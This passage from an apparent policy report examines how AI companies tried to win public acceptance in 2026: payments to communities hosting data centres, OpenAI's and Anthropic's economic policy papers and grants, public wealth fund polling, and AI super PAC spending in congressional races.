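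Raising the offer more than fivefold within weeks also gave residents a reason to hold out for more. Nobody has polled the 4,500 households, and people who post in a group formed to stop the project are bound to be more hostile to it than their neighbours. The supervisors' June vote is the latest reported, and their 180 days end around 5 December 2026.

In Middlesex Township, also in Pennsylvania, supervisors voted 2–0 despite local opposition for a project that is part of a 16-building complex and comes with a $14 million community benefits agreement, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). The agreement is worth less than a tenth of NorthPoint's offer. The two townships may differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the amount of money offered does not determine whether a project is approved.

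### A lazy river in Michigan and a refusal in Oklahoma

Saline Township, Michigan, voted in 2025 to block a $43 billion data centre for OpenAI. The developer sued, and the township settled in return for benefits that included a few million dollars for emergency services and farmland preservation. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies later gave $10 million to the city of Saline, which the developer had not sued, to renovate its recreation centre. The plans include a waterfall and a lazy river.

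Once it was clear that the project would go ahead, the city's mayor, Brian Marl, invited the developers to lunch and showed them round the building. They rang him at eight o'clock on the Friday evening before the groundbreaking to offer the money. Marl told Hoplamazian that the companies were obviously trying to ingratiate themselves and that he did not think the gift was "game-changing locally". Residents who want to stop the project still call him and ask for meetings. The companies had won the right to build through a lawsuit, which probably did not help. The gift was also small for them, at about 0.02% of the project's cost.

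Google's offers were less well received in Osage County, Oklahoma. A volunteer fire department there turned down $250,000, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a planned data centre. It refused even though it clearly needed money and a data centre could have added to its work.

Osage County's commissioners also rejected Google's terms. According to one of them, Steve Talburt, the company offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes. When the commissioners asked for more, Google left the county out of the tax agreement, which it could do because the neighbouring city of Sand Springs had annexed the land and negotiated its own agreement. Later a Google contractor visited Talburt and offered extra money for schools or infrastructure. He declined, saying that "Osage County is not going to sell out".

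Talburt had earlier refused to sign Google's non-disclosure agreements, and one of three lawsuits over the project alleges a lack of government openness. A gift does not resolve a complaint about secrecy and may add to the suspicion. But refusing the money did not stop the project. Google lost some goodwill, the county and its firefighters went without the money, and Sand Springs kept its deal.

### Who paid the Louisiana teachers?

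The best-known payments went to school staff in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building its largest data centre, Hyperion. (Louisiana calls its counties parishes.) In 2026 certified teachers with enough service were due $50,900 each and other staff up to $17,000, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Teachers Receive Massive Bonuses After Big Tech's Data Center Comes To Town*. The largest bonus the year before was $10,200. Teachers there earn about $29,000 to $52,000 a year, so for some the bonus exceeded a year's pay.

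The teachers' bonuses came from taxes, though Hoplamazian wrote that they came "from Meta", which makes them sound like a gift. Louisiana Radio Network attributed them to higher tax revenue from the project. So did The Wall Street Journal, whose headline and summary are reprinted on a page by Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, titled *The Teachers Getting $50,000 Bonuses Thanks to a Massive Meta Data Center*.

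Richland's schools pay staff a share of the local sales tax every year, and in 2026 the payments were suddenly far larger. Other Louisiana school systems have similar arrangements. The Jena Times (2023) reported that one paid about $2,000 to each employee in a job that requires a degree, using a sales tax that dates from 1980.

The tax money came from construction, since builders pay sales tax on their materials and thousands of workers pay it on what they buy locally. The school board gets 53% of the proceeds, according to Newswav's *Thousands of Teachers Set for Massive Year-End Checks* (2026), and the rest goes to the parish's governing council and law enforcement.

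The board could not simply have spent the windfall on classrooms instead of $50,000 bonuses. The Richland Parish School Board (2026) explained that all but two of its taxes have fixed purposes, such as salaries and school safety. The other two pay for books, repairs and electricity, and the board is asking voters to renew them on 12 December.

The table compares these revenues with the tax break that Louisiana gave Meta. The figures for the parish's earlier collections come from Richland Today's *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish*. The later figures are from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *For the Children?* by the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank that favours the project. The tax break figure is a Sherwood News estimate, reported by Angelo (2026) in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*.

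| What | Period | $ million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parish sales and use tax | Year to July 2024 | 19.3 | Richland Today |
| Parish sales and use tax | Year to July 2025 | 21.3 | Richland Today |
| Parish sales and use tax | First nine months of the next fiscal year | 42.9 | Pelican Institute |
| Separate tax payment by Meta | May 2026 | 22.4 | Pelican Institute |
| Meta's estimated exemption from state and local sales tax | 20 years | 3,300 | Angelo |

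The exemption is worth about 77 times what the parish collected in those nine months, or enough for about 65,000 bonuses of $50,900. Sherwood News calculated its figure by applying Louisiana's 9.56% combined sales tax rate to the roughly $35 billion that Meta might spend on chips. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies, told Angelo that the estimate was conservative.

The comparison is imperfect because the state bears part of the loss and Meta might have built elsewhere without the exemption. Meta also pays the parish a 1% rate in place of the normal tax on equipment, according to Moneywise. If that rate applies to all $35 billion, the parish would receive about $350 million and Meta would save around $3 billion.

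The teachers' gains may also be short-lived, because sales tax revenue will probably fall when construction ends. Building materials are taxed, but the servers are largely exempt. Meta expects more than 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. Its payments in lieu of property tax will continue, but Goldman (2026) found in *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos* that few details of that agreement are public.

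Sarah Morris, who teaches third and fourth grade, told Louisiana Radio Network that the size of the bonus had shocked her and that it was now easier to come to work "with a little pep in your step". Meta does not choose who receives the money and could not withhold it from a teacher who criticised the project, so she can welcome it without owing the company anything. Richland Today reported that Meta has also made gifts in the parish, including support for a board that improves public spaces.

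People outside the schools had a more mixed experience. Goldman interviewed a couple whose taco business was doing well from the site's orders, and another couple who had spent more than $40,000 of their savings on a food truck and lost most of their customers when a contractor hired an out-of-state caterer. Erika James, a mother of two in nearby Monroe, had several rent increases in six months and then an eviction notice for paying one day late. The property's owner told her husband that the decision came from above him, to make room for other tenants, and that he disagreed with it. A bonus for teachers does not help her, and teachers' extra spending could push local prices up a little.

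Rob Cleveland, who runs the regional development agency, accepted the complaints about housing and traffic but called those about jobs "silly". He argued that the area had few other options.

### What the law allows

Opponents in Hazle used the word "bribe" loosely, but American law does limit what developers and officials can agree to. Bribery means offering or accepting something of value in return for an official act, such as a vote, even if the money goes to a relative or a favourite charity. The rule exists so that officials judge a project by its effects and the zoning code. Without it, a rich enough developer could buy an approval and leave neighbours unprotected.

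Daniel Metzger, of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Hoplamazian that anti-bribery laws largely prevent a council from openly accepting benefits in exchange for its approval. But officials can negotiate benefits connected to the harm a project might do. For example, a town might limit a data centre's water use or make its owner pay for the extra emergency services it needs.

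The Supreme Court has separately limited what officials can demand in return for a building permit. Any condition must address a harm the project would cause and be roughly in proportion to it, and since 2013 the court has applied this rule to demands for money. A council could probably require a developer to pay for a fire engine, but not for a lazy river at a public pool. The rule doesn't affect the money for Saline's recreation centre because the companies donated it after the township had settled, and the city had not made it a condition of anything.

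The Hazle grants are harder to classify. Private residents may accept money from a developer, and NorthPoint made its offer in public. But township supervisors live in the township, so their households might qualify for $10,000 if the project goes ahead. Pennsylvania's ethics law makes an exception for decisions that affect an official in the same way as the general public, which would probably cover the supervisors. Even a lawful offer can strike people as improper. In Swiss surveys in the 1990s about a nuclear waste site, offering residents money reduced their support.

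A community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises a locality specific payments, jobs or limits on harm, makes such promises legal and binding. A draft on the Pennsylvania website Grolyco says that state planning law forbids demanding money as part of zoning, so it proposes a separate contract that gives "the community's support" in return for payment. Residents' groups can make that bargain more safely than officials can, because they have no official vote that a payment could buy. They can promise to speak in favour of a project or to drop a lawsuit.

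### Binding contracts and unprotected towns

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the first formal benefits agreements for an American data centre. The developers must use only clean energy, hire locally, report every year and pay $20 million into community development funds. That is far less than NorthPoint has offered Hazle, but Lancaster can sue if the developers do not pay. The annual reports also make the clean energy rule easier to enforce, because they show the city what energy the data centre uses.

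An agreement is enforceable only if both the developer and somebody with the right to sue sign it. It also needs definite sums, dates and duties, since a judge can enforce a payment of $20 million much more easily than a promise to be a good neighbour. NorthPoint described its Hazle package as "binding financial commitments", but the township has little to enforce until the company signs a contract. Informal donations like those Google offered are weaker still, because a company can usually withdraw a gift it has not yet made.

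Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, told Hoplamazian that the evidence on whether benefits agreements leave communities better off is mixed, especially in small towns. Communities rarely bargain on equal terms with a developer and struggle to hold one to account afterwards. She also warned that the payments can stop if the developer sells the site or goes bankrupt.

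A company that buys a data centre does not automatically take on the seller's promises to the town. The town can insist on a clause requiring any new owner to accept them, or have the obligations recorded against the land. Bankruptcy is harder to guard against, since a bankrupt company can often abandon a contract and leave the town waiting with its other creditors for a fraction of the money. Payment in advance or a bank guarantee would give better protection. In Hazle, the $7 million a year for the township would be the part of the package most at risk, because it depends on somebody being able and willing to pay for 15 years.

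Ellendale, a town of 1,100 people in North Dakota, has done well without any such agreement. Its data centre has more than tripled the town's tax base, which the mayor, Don Flaherty, expects to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years. The town is planning a better senior centre and ambulance hall. Residents are saving on electricity because their utility earns more by selling power to the data centre. Flaherty did not negotiate formally with the developer, Applied Digital, and admits that this may have been naive.

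Taxes gave Ellendale much of what other towns have had to bargain for, and they have an advantage over a contract with a developer because they generally apply to whoever owns the property. But they did not protect residents from the side effects. About 2,600 construction workers were in town during the summer of 2026, heavy trucks had torn up the roads, and some rents had doubled, forcing families to leave. There is also a constant hum at the edge of town. Flaherty worries that an AI bubble could burst and leave Ellendale behind, but he still calls this kind of project "the answer for rural America".

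## Policy papers, research grants and promises to share the gains

NorthPoint's cheques would go to the households of one township, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published plans meant to benefit everyone. They proposed taxing AI's profits, supporting people who lose their jobs and giving citizens a share of the wealth. The plans address the complaint that AI will mainly enrich people who are already rich. These measures would be large concessions if carried out, but most of them depend on laws that no legislature has passed.

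### OpenAI's twenty ideas

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper on how to prepare for AI that outperforms the smartest humans. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper and that Altman compared its ideas to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and oversight. The table covers the main ones on money and work, and two that OpenAI could adopt immediately. The last column gives this report's judgement of what each idea requires, as OpenAI did not sort them this way.

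| Idea | What it would do | Could OpenAI act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Modernise the tax base | Tax capital and AI-driven gains more heavily | No |
| Adaptive safety nets | Expand cash, training and wage insurance automatically in a crisis | No |
| Portable benefits | Let health care and pensions follow workers between jobs | No |
| Public Wealth Fund | Give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth | Partly, by donating shares |
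| Right to AI | Make AI affordable and widely available | Partly, by cutting prices |
| Efficiency dividends | Turn productivity gains into higher pay or shorter hours | Yes, for its own staff |
| Public input | Let representative groups help to decide how AI behaves | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities about failures and near misses | Yes |

The tax proposals include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. The reasoning is that governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so if AI moves income from workers to company owners, tax revenue could shrink just as more people need help. Congress would also set a threshold for disruption in advance, and extra safety-net payments would begin without another vote when the economy crossed it.

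The wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, so that people who own no shares would also gain. OpenAI did not explain in detail how the government would pay for the fund.

### How much would a share of OpenAI be worth?

The idea of a fund became more concrete in the summer. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies, and that President Trump had said he would talk to their executives about "giving back". Trump predicted that "the public will become very rich". Sanders wanted half of the companies' stock, but no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*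 reported that OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares. The company had reportedly been discussing a fund with the White House for more than a year, so the idea predated the April paper.

At the $850 billion valuation that Stan used, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 1% stake would be worth $25 each, and Sanders's 50% stake about $1,250. A fund that kept a 5% stake and paid out 4% of its value every year would send each person $5 a year. These amounts would grow if other companies joined or if OpenAI's value rose.

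Still, unlike a policy paper, a donation of shares would cost OpenAI's owners money. It would also give the government a financial interest in a company it is supposed to regulate. Salvaggio's *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) compared the fund to enrolling every citizen in a generative AI mutual fund, which would tie social programmes to the industry's success. Supporters see this tie as the fund's purpose. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argued that as machines produce more of the wealth, most of it will go to those who "own the robots", so more people need to be owners.

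### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) released its Economic Policy Framework on 10 June. The framework matches its proposals to how bad unemployment becomes, which makes it easier to see which ones the company supports now and which it would support only in an emergency.

Anthropic wants the government to extend the investment accounts it has begun to open for newborns if unemployment reaches about 5%, close to the 4.3% rate at the time. Young adults and workers in exposed occupations would get accounts next, and eventually all working-age adults would. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to hold shares in AI companies too. It concedes that the accounts would not help anyone who loses a job soon, but it puts them first because investments need years to grow, so the government has to start before the damage is visible.

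At about 10% unemployment, the priority would be longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the rate at which firms replace workers, provided they apply to every firm, because a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. The third level is unemployment above historical peaks (the American record is about 25%, in the Great Depression). For this level, Anthropic lists a basic income, public wealth funds and levies on AI use, perhaps measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process, but it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

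Some news coverage made the offer sound firmer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies. In the essay he published with the framework, Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income, but only if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. In the framework, Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it doesn't name a rate or a date.

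Anthropic can do some of this without Congress. It already publishes data on how people use Claude at work, and says it is helping business customers retrain staff. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says voluntary action is no substitute for government rules that hold all companies to the same standard. The point about competition is fair, but it also suits a company that would rather not act before its rivals.

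Not every AI company has made such promises. In spring 2026 the French start-up Mistral took a 22-point plan for speeding up AI development in Europe to Brussels, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

### Who gets the research money

Both companies also offered to pay outsiders to study their ideas. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) promised grants of up to $100,000, along with credits for using its models, and drew more than 400 responses. In August the company chose 14 projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects run for six months and will report in 2027. The cash averages about $71,000 a project, and the total is under 2% of what OpenAI spent on national television advertising in 2025.

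The winners include the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy in which AI changes the balance between wages and profits. Some winners' projects have less to do with who gains from AI, such as a São Paulo hospital's planned test of software for organising patients' records.

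Anthropic committed far more, $200 million for research and $150 million for fellowships that send early-career people to spread the benefits of AI in American communities. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets most research grants at $5 million to $30 million and none below $1 million, so the fund might pay for between seven and 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and non-profit groups with experience of large field experiments can apply, but individuals cannot. Anthropic wants grantees to publish findings at key stages instead of waiting for the end. The agenda does not identify who will choose the grantees.

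Some of these studies could produce evidence that nobody has now. Anthropic is willing to pay for large trials of investment accounts, guaranteed jobs and basic incomes that people could live on. It also suggests pilots in which a data centre pays local residents a continuing return, which would last longer than NorthPoint's single $10,000 grant.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, supports community groups instead of researchers. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 American non-profits, an average of just under $200,000 each. The grants were unrestricted, so the groups did not have to spend the money on AI. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the company's success.

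### Preparation or a change of subject?

The companies' best argument is that they expect a serious shock and that governments are not ready for one. Lucia Velasco, an economist who once led AI policy at a United Nations technology office, told Goldman that OpenAI was right about governments falling behind. She also called it "the most interested party" in the debate and did not want the conversation to end with the company that started it. The think tank Searchlight, in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, found a "solid foundation of redistributive ideas" in OpenAI's paper and advised lawmakers to hold the company to them. A company that has publicly called for higher taxes on capital will find it harder to oppose them later.

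Critics doubt that OpenAI means to pursue any of it. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that the ideas require enormous political effort and will not happen merely because a company has listed them. He would have been more impressed if the industry had put its lobbying money behind them. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, credited OpenAI with writing the ideas down but said she had heard all of them in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024.

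Salvaggio objects that talking about a future of abundance lets OpenAI avoid questions about its present conduct, such as the lawsuits from authors and journalists. He also notes that OpenAI asks governments to set up public input into AI systems when it could invite that input itself. Anthropic's plan is less open to the first criticism because part of it applies at today's unemployment rate and comes with $350 million, but the measures that would cost AI companies the most are also the furthest off.

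The suspicion that the grants buy friendly research is harder to judge, since OpenAI's grantees have yet to report. The sums are small for large think tanks, and both companies published their terms. The teachers' union that takes money from both later demanded bans and a technology tax. The companies are more likely to influence research through the choice of questions. OpenAI required applicants to start from an idea in its own paper, and the project on data centres examines how states can expand their power supply to meet demand, whereas residents of Lowell or Hazle might have started with whether to build the centres.

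Anthropic's larger grants carry more risk of this kind. A university centre that depends on $20 million from one company has reason to avoid displeasing it, and some of the research concerns taxes that Anthropic would have to pay. An outside panel with the final say over grants would reduce the risk, as would a guarantee that researchers can publish unwelcome results.

### What the companies did about actual laws

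Critics' best evidence against OpenAI is its record on safety laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most powerful models, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. Salvaggio pointed out that OpenAI's 2026 paper recommends audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. He acknowledged that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making these rules, or to the bill's details, more than to its goals. OpenAI has pressed to stop states from passing their own AI laws, according to TechCentral.ie, but Congress has not required audits nationally.

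Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits. He has also accused the company of trying to intimidate critics while California debated SB 53, a later safety law that Anthropic endorsed. Calvin hoped the paper meant an end to attacks on politicians who support such rules, and mentioned Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helps to fund. OpenAI responded to such complaints in June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it had given nothing to super PACs and that no outside political group spoke for it.

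The promises on energy have a similar problem. OpenAI wrote that data centres should "pay their own way". Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* compared this with an investigation that found Microsoft and a trade group had secured a clause in European law that keeps information about data centres' environmental impact from the public. This is better evidence against Microsoft, which had promised American towns more openness that January, than against OpenAI.

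There is much less of a record on taxes and shared ownership. The nearest thing to a test is the difference between the public stakes that Sanders and OpenAI support. OpenAI accepts the principle, but at 1% to 5% compared with Sanders's 50%.

### What the public thinks of a wealth fund

A July 2026 poll found that 69% of Americans would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) also describes the supporters as Americans, but *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) describes them as employees. If only employees answered, the figure leaves out most retired people. Either way, it is higher than the share with negative views of AI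 in any of the general polls, so the idea probably appeals to some people who are neutral about the technology or like it.

The 69% supported Sanders's version, a compulsory transfer of half the stock. They might regard a voluntary gift of 5% as a good start or as an insult. Support for the fund also does not mean acceptance of AI. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported the result together with falling trust in companies, and people may want to take half of a company's shares because they distrust it. Trump may be right that giving something back would be "very popular", but it may not make the companies more popular.

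Nobody seems to have tested whether support changes when people learn who proposed a fund. There is reason to expect it would, since most Americans do not trust companies to develop AI responsibly. A pollster could describe the same fund to everyone, telling a third of them that it was OpenAI's idea, a third that it was Sanders's and the rest nothing about its origin.

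## Super PACs and lobbying in the 2026 American elections

Most of the measures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy papers would need an act of Congress. In 2026 people close to each company spent heavily on congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums. Unlike a commercial for Gemini, this spending can help a company get the laws it wants without winning over the public, if enough politicians are grateful to it or afraid of it.

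### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the larger of two rival networks, started in August 2025. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, it copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake builds up a large fund, punishes a few opponents and rewards friends in both parties. Leading the Future therefore has one arm for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican ones, American Mission. In October 2026 a third committee, Building the Future, began supporting candidates who favour data centres. The network's non-profit, Build American AI, paid for the TikTok videos about China and does not have to name its donors.

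Citation Needed lists $80.8 million in donations to the super PACs, about $75 million of it from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, which presumably includes pledges and money for the non-profit.

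Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because Brockman had donated to a super PAC that supports President Trump. OpenAI missed its user targets that spring. Either the boycott or competition from Claude and Gemini could explain the shortfall.

Public First was formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it, and like Leading the Future, it has an arm for each party, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because the group can use the $20 million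 for other activities and spend other donors' money on campaigns.

Carson dislikes the description of his group as Anthropic's tool. He told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything (Newsday, 2026). By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check how much of the total came from Anthropic's investors and staff. Some gave openly, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave the network's super PACs $1 million, and several employees who gave six-figure sums.

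Meta put $45 million into its own super PAC to fight AI bills in state legislatures, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). On the other side, Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation.

### What the networks disagree about

The main dispute is over preemption, the federal override of state law. Leading the Future wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one set of national rules, which would give companies a single rulebook instead of as many as fifty. Critics argue that Congress has passed very little AI legislation, so cancelling state laws first could leave almost no rules. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate national safeguards.

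The two networks disagree less than the advertising suggested. Both support some safeguards and overlap on protecting children online, according to an article republished on Rep. Lieu's website. Leading the Future says it favours regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. But Congress moves slowly, so a candidate who agrees to wait for it is in practice offering AI companies several more years without binding rules.

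The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission commercial that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The ad presented technology investment in Texas as a way to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI. The group spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary. Most voters who saw the ad probably didn't know that an AI network had paid for it, so his win is poor evidence of what they think about AI.

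### The race for New York's 12th district

The networks' biggest fight was over a Manhattan seat in Congress that a Democrat was certain to win in November, so the Democratic primary on 23 June decided the race. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025. The law requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law, according to Newsday. It still tried to keep Bores out of Congress.

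Public First and its allies then backed Bores. Rival candidates began calling him a pawn in a fight between two companies, and Leading the Future made the same charge. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds had spent millions to send Bores to Congress. That was true, though a $10 million threat against Bores had come first.

Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Reports of what AI groups spent on the race vary widely. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* put it at roughly $20 million, while Rogelberg (2026) put it at $27 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The table compares five counts, including one from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which follows federal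 filings, and one from City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine that cited Politico.

| Source | What it counted | For Bores ($ million) | Against Bores ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All AI groups, earlier in the campaign | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Newsday | Anthropic-linked groups, before the vote | over 10 | 7.6 |
| City & State | Anthropic-linked groups and Larsen's | about 18 | about 8 |
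| Rogelberg | All AI groups, after the vote | 19 | 8 |
| Citation Needed | The two main networks only | 13.2 | 8.2 |

Much of the difference arises because the groups were still spending when the earlier counts appeared. The rest depends on which groups are counted. Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million for Bores, and two smaller groups, one of them Larsen's, spent most of the other $6 million supporting him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) confirms that three committees together spent nearly $19 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two networks, and it matches the $13.2 million for Bores plus just over $8 million against him. The "about $15M" given for Public First in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, does not fit any of these figures. The best estimates are about $8.2 million against Bores and $19 million for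 him.

A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to promote Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together with the money spent attacking Bores, that made about $18 million on Lasher's side, almost exactly what outside groups spent for Bores. Lasher also had the support of Nadler, the retiring congressman, and observers had expected Lasher to win. These facts make it hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, or to conclude that voters punished Bores for the outside money spent on his behalf.

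Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which Nathan Calvin of Encode AI took as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. In Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI regulation, so he has reason to tell the story this way. The $19 million in friendly advertising must also have helped Bores, though he would probably not have received it without the attacks.

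The industry also gained little in policy, although Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the networks were partly addressing other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target legislators who wrote AI laws without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would defend them. A state legislator who watched this race might decide to co-sponsor the next AI bill rather than lead it, which would benefit Leading the Future but wouldn't show up in an election result. A more ambitious legislator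 might be encouraged to lead one, because the attacks made Bores famous.

### How much AI money went into November's races

AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, a figure often used in headlines, but most of it was cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the crypto industry's share at about $170 million. Stan, using White's tracker, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. About a third of the AI total went to the Bores race.

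The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, and then became much more cautious. In late October he found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes his analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October while holding $34 million in cash. Sledge also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

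Sledge attributes the networks' caution to a realisation of how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may be right, but another possible explanation is that giving to candidates who are sure to win is a cheap way to make friends in the next Congress, while unspent money still worries politicians who could be targeted as Bores was. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

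It spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Estimates of the spending on Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because some include later filings.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. AI groups had spent in nine of them. The table shows the AI groups' spending, including some from the primaries, but not cryptocurrency money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that spends on AI, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

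| Race | AI group and its side | $ million | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (R) | 4.1 | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Rogers (R) | 1.0 | No |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, for Marques (R) | 0.96 | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Collins (R) | 0.81 | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, for Buckhout (R) | 0.51 | No |
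| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout (R) | 0.61 | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Hinson (R) | 0.17 | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Marshall (R) | 0.08 | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Ricketts (R) | 0.26 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First and You Can Push Back, for Rutinel (D) or against Evans (R) | 1.58 | Yes |

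AI groups spent about $7.6 million on the losing sides of these races and $2.5 million on the winning sides. Leading the Future lost both of its races, and Public First won two of three. These sums are small, together about an eighth of AI groups' total spending. White's widely quoted figure of $74.7 million for the losing side of competitive races is mostly the $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and AI was not the reason for that spending.

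Super PACs' success rates look much higher when they include safe seats. Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups have also backed likely winners. In April, according to Fox News, Leading the Future was "fresh off a string of primary wins" and pledged $1.5 million to three more Republicans in reliably Republican districts. Trump had already endorsed two of them.

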